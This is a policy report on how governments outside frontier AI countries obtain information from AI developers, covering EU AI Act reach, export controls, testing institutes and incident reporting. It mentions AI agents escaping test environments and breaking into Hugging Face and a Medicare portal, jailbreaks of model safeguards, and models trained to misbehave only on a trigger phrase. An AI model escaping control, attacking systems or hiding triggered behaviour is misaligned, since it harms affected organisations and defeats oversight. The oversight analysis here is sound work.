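The Commission is still in a better position than Australia, which had to accept whatever OpenAI chose to offer. A company that misleads the Commission risks a fine. But outsiders cannot judge how much useful evidence the requests have produced. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier declined to give details, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. The same report puts the AI Office's staff at about 125. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers that far too few. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

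### Models that are not on the market

The Hugging Face breach mainly involved an internal research model, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such a model.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters reads Article 2(8) as exempting pre-market testing, and the duty to report incidents as tied to the market. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament have also warned that the current rules do not cover testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the exclusion does not apply to tests in real-world conditions. But the Act defines these as trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental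 escape hardly fits that definition.

The Commission can point to other parts of the text. Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Under Recital 115, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, providers should report a serious incident caused by a model's development. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said more cautiously that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, not to override them, so they would have to reconcile Article 55 with Article 2(8), which no court has done yet.

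The Commission may not need to win that argument over the Hugging Face breach. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, according to the Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, so OpenAI had reporting duties for it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, considers the breach reportable but doubts that future incidents will be. The Commission's 2025 guidelines may also help, because they treat everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. An unreleased model would then be covered if it shared its pre-training with one on sale, though only the developer can easily tell whether it did.

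Purely internal use is harder to classify, because recital 97 can be read two ways. It exempts a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer that kept a powerful model to write its own software could therefore claim the exemption, while the AI Office could cite the next sentence to argue that the duties still apply. Signatories of the Code of Practice agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. However, they have to give the AI Office a full safety report only when they put the model on the market, so a model that a company keeps for itself may never have one.

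The Act is weakest against models that developers sell only outside the EU. Suppose Larkfield had no European customers and its agent damaged a clinic in Lyon. The Act covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the Union, but recital 22 refers to output intended for use there, and nobody intended the agent's output to be used in Lyon. The recitals and the Code do not resolve this problem. Regnier has claimed that the Commission can enforce the Act against "any provider" that loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. That would cover Larkfield, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 2. France would have a stronger legal basis in its computer crime law, but it would have the same trouble getting evidence as any other affected state.

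### The wait for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. European officials wanted to know what the model could do to European systems. The AI Office could not yet demand access, so the officials had to rely on Anthropic's goodwill.

Anthropic offered model access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen pointed out at the time that developers would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to models from August. OpenAI planned to give the AI Office access to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to MLex's *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*. But the EU waited months to test Anthropic's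 Mythos after American export control orders, according to AFP, and an unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again. If AFP means the order that Anthropic received in June, which lasted 18 days, it cannot explain the whole delay.

Since August, the AI Office has in principle been able to use Article 92 to demand access to a model like this, but it would first have to establish that the model was on the EU market. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so supplying the model to a single European bank under contract would probably count. If Anthropic supplied it only to American organisations, the Act would probably not apply. A developer that planned to have only a few dozen users also loses little by leaving Europe out. Developers are most likely to restrict a release when they consider a model dangerous, so the threat of losing the market is weakest for some of the models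 that regulators most want to examine.

An export ban would be an even greater obstacle. A company that broke the ban would face punishment at home, possibly including criminal charges, while one that defied the AI Office would face a fine or the loss of European sales. The Commission could bar the model from Europe, but that would not allow it to test the model.

### South Korea and other countries without frontier developers

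South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU law, it covers conduct abroad that affects the domestic market or users. Foreign companies above certain revenue or user thresholds must appoint a local representative. Developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations must assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, inspect a company's premises in Korea and order the company to stop or correct what it is doing.

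The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that small would matter little to a frontier developer, which would have more reason to worry about its Korean customers and its relations with the ministry.

Most countries have asked for less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no frontier developer, including Kenya, Brazil, Japan and the EU itself. It also includes Britain, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills. They recorded each provision on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a complete search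 turned up nothing on one of these subjects, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

The search produced 101 relevant documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions addressed at least three of the four subjects, eleven addressed all four, and five had more than one provision on each. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Only the EU and South Korea had binding law requiring model providers across the whole economy to assess systemic risks, and only the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. South Korea's strongest rules on reporting serious incidents applied only to particular sectors. Across the sample, fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment required anyone to send the results to a named authority, so a government could have such a provision and never see an assessment.

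The researchers acknowledge that the EU was bound to do well because they drew their four subjects partly from EU law. They also left out defence and did not count duties to report near misses. Their working paper covers what the rules require, not whether companies obey them.

Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers over whether a country without strong rules would benefit from the EU's. Some argue that a company can sell the same model everywhere but give full documentation only to Europeans, since extra paperwork for one market is cheap. Others reply that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that building a separate version for each market would be expensive. Both could be right, and other countries would then get the safer model without the documents a monitoring agency needs.

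### When a company would rather disclose

A simple rule, which is only illustrative, helps to explain why the size of a market matters so much. Suppose a company discloses information if the cost of disclosure is below the expected penalty plus the expected loss of market:

*C* < (*q* × *r* × *F*) + (*x* × *M*)

*C* is the cost of disclosure, including staff time, lost secrets and the risk of lawsuits. *F* is the fine for refusing, *q* is the chance that the regulator imposes it, and *r* is the share of it the regulator can collect. *M* is the profit the company would lose if the country excluded it, and *x* is the chance of exclusion. The figures below are invented.

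| | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of disclosure (*C*) | $40 million | $40 million |
| Fine (*F*) | $300 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a fine (*q*) | 30% | 30% |
| Share collected (*r*) | 100% | 10% |
| Profit at stake (*M*) | $3 billion | $60 million |
| Chance of exclusion (*x*) | 5% | 5% |
| Expected penalty | $90 million | $0.3 million |
| Expected loss of market | $150 million | $3 million |
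| Total expected loss | $240 million | $3.3 million |
| Company's choice | Disclose | Refuse |

Whether the fines can be collected does not change either result. By refusing, the company would still expect to lose $150 million if the large market collected no fines, and only $6 million if the small market collected all of its fines.

If the small country convinced the company that the chance of exclusion was 70%, the expected loss would be $42.3 million and the company would disclose. But few would believe this threat from a government whose hospitals depended on the model. Asking for something cheap would be easier. If the company had already written the same report for the EU, sending a copy might cost $1 million, and even the expected loss under the small market's original figures would be enough to persuade it.

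The rule assumes that the regulator knows what to ask for. If the company thought there was only a 10% chance that anyone would find out about an incident, the large market's $240 million would shrink to $24 million, and the company would keep quiet. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the EU has created a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may make secrecy riskier. A real company would also consider its reputation and whether one disclosure would encourage thirty other governments to ask for the same.

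Italy won concessions from OpenAI in 2023. At the end of March its data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after publishing more about its use of data and adding an age check. Italy is a medium-sized market, but authorities in the rest of the EU could have followed its example under the same law, so OpenAI had more at stake than its Italian users. A country acting alone would have less influence. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer believe, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, that only a handful of states can enforce their digital rules abroad. They advise the others to regulate local businesses that use foreign models, and to influence developers by working together on technical standards.

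### How the United States gained access to Chinese audit files

A dispute over accounting provides the best evidence that the threat of exclusion can open records in another country. Since 2002, American law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. China did not allow full inspections in mainland China or Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. A revised Chinese securities law, in force from March 2020, also barred foreign regulators from directly gathering evidence in China. Meanwhile, more than 200 Chinese companies were raising money from American investors. One of them, Luckin Coffee, disclosed in 2020 that staff had invented about $300 million in sales.

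That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which barred a company's shares from trading in the United States if the board could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. In August 2022, the board and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete files and interview staff. More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining two firms. In December, the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed, so they were evidently not limited to audits chosen to look good.

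Years of negotiation before the law had not achieved this. The law gave China a deadline and left American officials little room to postpone the ban. China also wanted its companies to keep their access to American capital, which they could not easily replace. But two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, so some of the most sensitive records may have moved out of the inspectors' reach.

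An AI regulator should not expect the same success. Auditors write their files knowing that an inspector may read them, but the logs of an internal experiment may make sense only to the engineers who ran it. Very few countries have a market that matters as much to AI developers as American capital did to Chinese companies. For most frontier models, the American government would have to tolerate the disclosure. Even with its advantages, the United States waited 20 months after the law passed for the agreement.

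### Objections to rules that reach abroad

Some governments see such rules as interference in how they regulate their own companies. Defenders reply that a condition of sale only governs entry to the market, and that a company can decline to enter. This is a good answer for a model on sale in Europe, but less convincing for an experiment in San Francisco that involved no European customer, because the EU would in effect be supervising American research. The regulator has a much better claim if it asks only about experiments that damaged systems in its territory, since the effects principle gives it a basis for asking.

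A developer's home government may also retaliate. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension. A regulator can make retaliation less likely by treating companies from all countries alike, as the AI Office did when it also wrote to Chinese developers, and by asking questions long before it imposes fines. But for a small country that exports a lot to the United States, tariffs could easily cost more than the information is worth.

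Companies can also keep products out of a market. In 2024, Meta said it would not release a new Llama model in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. When a developer leaves, residents lose a useful tool, and the regulator loses its leverage and any local customers it could have questioned. The model can still cause harm in the country if someone abroad uses it. Withdrawal from a large market is uncommon, though, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the EU's Code of Practice. Australia plans to make its own standards a condition of operating there. Its market is smaller, so it has more reason to keep compliance costs low.

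Finally, companies may face conflicting duties. The easier conflicts concern timing and paperwork, such as the different deadlines for reporting incidents in California, New York and the EU's code. Governments could reduce this burden by accepting the same form. Conflicts are much harder to resolve when home law forbids disclosure, as an American export order or China's Data Security Law might. A regulator could excuse companies that asked their government for permission and were refused, but that would encourage governments to refuse. The alternative is to exclude a company because of its government's decision. This seems unfair to the company, but the United States threatened to do it to Chinese companies in 2020, and China then allowed the audit inspections.

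## What a country can learn by testing, agreement and its own reporting

Few governments can credibly threaten to shut a developer out of their market. The others can still test models that anyone can download, ask developers for early access to the rest, and collect reports of harm at home.

### Tests of Chinese open-weight models

Officials who test an open-weight model on their own computers don't need anyone's permission and can keep their questions secret from the developer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main federal body that tests AI models, tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek this way in September 2025, comparing them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models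 in that test.

In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the assessment. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open model. In the other test, the model had to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

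| Measure | Kimi K3 | Strongest American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that the model used to run any code it liked, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the table compares the models' capabilities rather than what ordinary customers can get them to do. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is better evidence of the gap.

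The AI Security Institute also found that, on cyber tasks, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at its current size, a government that learns of a dangerous skill in a closed model has roughly half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same skill. A government that can test only open models can at least estimate what closed models could do half a year ago.

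These tests cannot show what data Moonshot used, whether an earlier version attacked anyone during training, or whether the company has a stronger model in internal use. Moonshot warns in its release notes that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. Officials can measure how often that happens, but only Moonshot knows what its staff saw before they wrote the warning. A developer could also train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and testers who never typed that phrase would miss the misbehavior.

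Chinese developers may not keep publishing their best models. In early July, the Chinese government reportedly talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones, according to Nayyar (2026) in *‘It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma’*. Foreign officials could keep the copies they already had, but these would soon be out of date.

Officials can test a closed model too, by opening an account like any other customer. But they will be testing it with its safeguards on, so if it refuses to attack a test network, they cannot tell whether it lacks the skill. The developer can also see what they ask. Anthropic keeps data from customers' use of its Fable model for 30 days, so a ministry that used Fable to try out attacks on its own software would show an American company where it thought that software was weak.

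### What the UK institute gets by agreement

The AI Security Institute avoids some of these problems because developers give it models before release, under voluntary agreements. It can get a version without the usual safeguards to test a model's capabilities, and it also tests the safeguards. Before Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the institute, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

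Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But they point out that it cannot legally force a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

Governments and developers also do not agree on how much access a tester needs. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. A developer could therefore give evaluators a model for three days or six weeks and call either sufficient. Some security researchers do not know which version of a model they have received or how much they may do with it. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. Britain's AI Security Institute cannot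 fine anyone, which probably makes companies more willing to work with it, but it has no recourse if they stop.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company from start to finish. The best one got more than halfway, and a full attempt cost about £65. In April, the AI Security Institute tested the restricted Claude Mythos Preview on the same kind of 32-step network attack it later used to test Kimi K3. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. People with access only to public models would not have known that a model could do this.

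The institute then spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Testers also saw the models carry out original security research without help, which they had not seen a model do before.

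The simulated network had no human defenders, so the result does not show that the models could break into a well-guarded company. OpenAI pointed out that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the version on sale has stricter safeguards. The institute, however, believes its results understate what the models can do.

Officials used the findings quickly. The Prime Minister saw them before they were public, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. It also advised them to disconnect any system that did not need to be online. The centre could give this advice without seeing OpenAI's training logs because the advice depends only on what an attacker could now do.

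For most other questions, the institute learns too little and too late. The AI Security Institute (2026) warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about this in a letter of 29 November. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, the letter says that growing internal use could mean governments learn what AI can do only after a long delay, and acknowledges that many of its figures come from the developers' own assessments.

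### The American order of June 2026

Britain's arrangement also depends on the American government. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos line with added safeguards for general use, on 9 June 2026, after giving US officials a preview and working with them to reduce the risks. According to The Stack, the institute's red-team lead posted on launch day that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a general way around those safeguards.

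At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product. The department can send one without first publishing a rule. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

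Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence. Nayyar cites press reports of another concern, that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company with links to China access to Mythos without the government's approval. The Associated Press also reported in June that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified American government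 systems. If that is correct, officials had a good reason to want time for repairs before foreigners could use the model, but a weaker reason to bar allied governments that could have helped with them.

On 26 June, the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to trusted partners, reportedly more than 100 American companies and agencies. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. On 30 June, after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access, the department lifted the controls on both models. Foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

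Allied governments objected that the United States had acted without consulting them. French President Emmanuel Macron, who was hosting a G7 summit that month, called the controls "strictly nationalist" and warned that American suppliers could be switched off overnight. The European Commission argued that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the policy volatile and argues that it undercut international work on AI safety. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued the US government over losing access.

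The June order shows that the American government can cut off foreign government testers, but it is not publicly known whether any lost access that month. The letter's wording would have covered the British institute's foreign staff, and at first it contained no exception for allies. However, the institute had tested Fable 5 before its launch and may have had a separate arrangement with Anthropic.

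### Britain loses and regains access

According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations on 1 September and, for the first time, did not give Britain's institute a new model to test before release. Anthropic did not explain why. The institute had meanwhile tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

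Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that, according to a senior American official, the aim was to ensure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The companies could legally have refused, but after what happened in June, few developers would want to risk angering the government.

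The United States dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and said a recent summit with King Charles had helped by bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

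Britain has the best-funded testing institute in the world and close ties with the United States, but ministers still had to intervene before it could be confident of seeing new models. Developers might not even agree to meet officials from a smaller country.

### Evaluators inside the company

Australia's parliamentary committee wants embedded evaluators, who would work inside a developer instead of waiting for it to send a finished model. They could read an agent's logs the day after it escaped from a test and ask the engineers what they had changed. They could also see how the company uses models it has not released, which tests of finished models and reports of harm would not routinely cover.

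How useful evaluators are to a foreign government depends on the terms they work under. They must be free to choose what to examine, which METR and Redwood Research were not when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. They also need permission to tell someone outside the company what they find. If the contract allows only a yearly public summary, officials abroad will not hear about an escape in time to search their own systems for traces of it. An evaluator who depends on the company for a salary or a renewed contract may hesitate to report bad news, so a public body or a group of governments would be a better employer.

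A few evaluators could read only a tiny sample of OpenAI's billions of test and training runs. The most useful right might be to see every alarm from the company's own monitoring and to check a random selection of the runs it didn't flag.

An evaluator's nationality could also be an obstacle. The June order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. A British or Australian evaluator in Anthropic's San Francisco office on 12 June would have lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 along with everyone abroad. An affected state could rely on an American evaluator, but it would need to know that American law allowed that person to share their findings.

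The American government has also gained expertise from the opposite arrangement. Nayyar cites reports that Anthropic placed several engineers at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, to help it use Mythos. Officials could ask people who understood the model technical questions directly. A foreign agency that bought the same model might only be able to contact customer support.

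### Data centres and public contracts as leverage

A country that cannot order a foreign developer to share information may be able to bargain for it. Australia could plausibly try this, because the data centres that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to use there still need approval. The government could offer faster approval, land or electricity in return for early access to models, prompt notice of incidents and a promise to keep certain logs in the country.

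This would not be simple to arrange. The company asking for approval is often a data-centre operator rather than an AI developer, so the developer would have to sign a separate agreement. Planning and investment laws may not let officials attach AI safety conditions to a building's approval. The government also has the most influence before it grants approval. Once people work at the site and banks have lent money for it, a threat to close it over a late incident report is hard to believe.

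Public contracts are easier to write. A health ministry that buys an AI service can require the supplier to keep records of each model version, report faults within two days and let the ministry's experts investigate. If the supplier has a local subsidiary that signs the contract, a local court can enforce it. But the ministry would learn mainly about the product it bought. Unless the contract also covered internal models, it would not require the supplier to report a model's escape from a training run.

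Several governments buying together could ask suppliers for more. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool their public purchasing of AI. The proposal is mainly meant to support their own industries, but the same buyers could agree on one set of reporting terms and refuse to buy from suppliers that rejected those terms. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise put negotiated guarantees of access first in their strategy for countries without frontier developers.

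Such guarantees would protect a country against a developer that changes its mind, but much less against the developer's government. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, its customers generally had no contractual remedy because the law required the shutdown. A country would also need a promise from Washington, and Narayan's answer suggests that he doesn't think even that would be permanent.

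### Reports from hospitals, banks and the public

A country can collect reports from its own institutions without foreign permission. Many countries already have the necessary channels, although they built them for other purposes. In the EU, operators of essential services such as electricity networks and hospitals must give an early warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Banks must report major computer failures and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Britain's medicines regulator takes reports of faulty medical devices, including software, from doctors and patients.

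These channels are good at detecting harm but often cannot show what caused it. Suppose a hospital in Country D uses software from a local firm, built on Larkfield's model, to write discharge letters. A pharmacist notices that some letters leave out the patient's blood-thinning drug. The pharmacist's report would look the same whether Larkfield had updated the model, the local firm had changed its instructions to the model, the hospital's database had stopped supplying part of the record, or a doctor had deleted the line.

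Investigators in Country D could settle some of this without Larkfield's help. They could ask the software firm for its change history and run the same patient records through the tool again. If the drug was missing only with the newer version of the model, the update would be the likely cause. But this test works only if someone recorded which version wrote each letter and Larkfield still offers the old one. If Larkfield has retired that version, the investigators would have to ask it what changed.

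Reports from several hospitals help only if officials know how many hospitals use each product. If 60% of the country's hospitals use Larkfield's model, officials should expect it to be involved in 12 of every 20 reports even if it is no worse than the others. Banking supervisors in the EU can get some of this information from the registers of suppliers, though a register may show which firm sold a service but not which model the service used. Australia's banking regulator has warned that reliance on overseas suppliers makes such risks harder to assess, according to Nayyar.

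Users can supply evidence that governments cannot easily demand. If a chatbot advises someone to stop taking a medicine, that person can save the conversation and give it to a regulator, and no foreign law on evidence prevents this. In the EU, people can also ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. User complaints are uneven evidence, though, because people report answers that shocked them but rarely notice errors that are not obvious.

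Cyber agencies have the opposite problem from the hospital's pharmacist. They may notice an intruder straight away but not learn who sent it. The National Cyber Security Centre found in March that attacks by AI models were usually noisy and fairly easy to detect. Hugging Face's investigators could follow the agents' steps in great detail, but it was OpenAI that disclosed whose they were. In late November 2026, an AI-assisted attack hit Britain's benefits department. On the fifth day, millions of claimants still could not use many of its online services, and the government had not said who was responsible, according to TRT Haber.

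A small change to existing forms would make these reports more useful. An organisation that reports an incident could state whether AI was involved, name the product and model version if known, and keep the inputs, outputs and a log of any actions the system took. The forms should allow "unknown" as an answer, since a hospital that has to name a cause on the first day will guess. Officials could then ask a foreign developer a specific question, such as whether one version had failed in the same way elsewhere, which is easier to answer than a general request for logs.

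Governments can also search for weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Two British pilot programmes used frontier models to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, NDTV Profit reports, and officials have been working to repair them faster. Officials can repair a flaw without knowing which model might have found it. But if they rely on American models for the search, another order like the one in June could interrupt it.

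## How governments now share information about AI across borders

The officials in Country D investigating the missing blood-thinners would make faster progress if they knew that hospitals in two other countries had reported the same fault. Governments have set up or proposed several ways to share such information, but none is known to legally require anyone to send anything. Most of the information known to have been shared across borders so far is test methods and published documents.

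| Channel | Who takes part | What should pass | Binding? | On record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network of testing institutes | Ten founding members, including the EU and the United States | Test methods and results | No | At least three joint tests |
| OECD incident monitor | The OECD, using news reports | Public accounts of harm | No | A public database |
| Hiroshima process reports | Developers that volunteer | Answers about how they manage risk | No | At least 20 company reports |
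| Paris Declaration | Up to nine governments and ten companies | Early warnings, test findings | No | A signed text |
| Singapore's pilot | Countries that are interested | Failures and near misses that users notice | No | A proposal and a promise of expert talks |
| US-China channel | The two governments | Notice of serious incidents | No published treaty | An agreement to set it up |

### What the testing institutes do together

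The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies that test AI. Its founding members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network adopted its present name in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator. China, one of the two main countries where AI is built, was not a founding member.

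The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test for the 2024 meeting. They examined Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had published, for academic knowledge, command of several languages and a tendency to invent facts when answering from a document. They also learned that small differences in testing method could change the scores.

In the second exercise, institutes tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Another AI model marked the answers, but its reliability also varied, so people had to check its marks. Such tests are useful to a country like Kenya, because a developer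 that tests mainly in English may not know how its model behaves in Kiswahili.

A third exercise, in 2025, tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and how well they could attack computer systems. The participants considered agent testing so new that they focused more on problems of method than on the scores.

The joint tests help small institutes test models properly, and countries that use the same method can compare their results. But the tests would not have warned Australia about the break-in at the Medicare portal. They examined models the institutes could already use, on tasks chosen in advance, and nobody in the network was reading OpenAI's logs.

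There is no public evidence that members share confidential results across the whole network, or that any rule requires them to. Pairs of members have cooperated more closely. The American and British institutes signed an agreement in April 2024, then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They assessed Kimi K3 in another bilateral project in 2026. Even this partnership proved fragile when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute.

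Sharing findings with all ten members of the network would be harder. A developer might let British testers see the weaknesses of an unreleased model on condition that they keep the findings confidential. It would have good reason to object if the testers passed them to the EU's AI Office, which is also a member and can fine the developer. Members with small budgets also have few confidential findings to offer in return.

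### What the OECD collects

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Software searches news reports, groups articles about the same event and sorts the events by type of harm. The monitor also includes hazards, which the OECD defines as events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Officials in any country can consult the monitor, and governments are not required to contribute to it.

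In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework to make incident reports from different countries comparable. It has 29 items, including the date of the incident, its severity, the people harmed and the task the system was performing. If Australia and Canada both used it, an analyst could find similar cases in the two countries without first working out what each government meant by "serious". The European Commission has said it wants its guidance on serious incidents to be consistent with the OECD's work. But governments can ignore the framework, and those that adopt it do not have to share their completed reports.

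The OECD also publishes company reports from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. Developers answer a questionnaire about how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct, with questions on subjects including testing, security, governance and incident handling. The OECD does not audit their answers.

The Hiroshima reports describe procedures, so a developer can say that it has a team for serious incidents and informs affected parties where appropriate without mentioning any actual incident. This gives foreign officials a stated practice to hold the company to and to compare with those of other developers. OpenAI took part in the first round in 2025, and the following year it took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in.

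### Why press-based counts miss events inside laboratories

A count based on press reports can include only events that the developer or an outsider makes public, so it will usually miss an escape during training that staff stop within an hour. On 1 September 2026, no database built from press reports would have included the break-in at the Medicare portal, although OpenAI had known about it for weeks.

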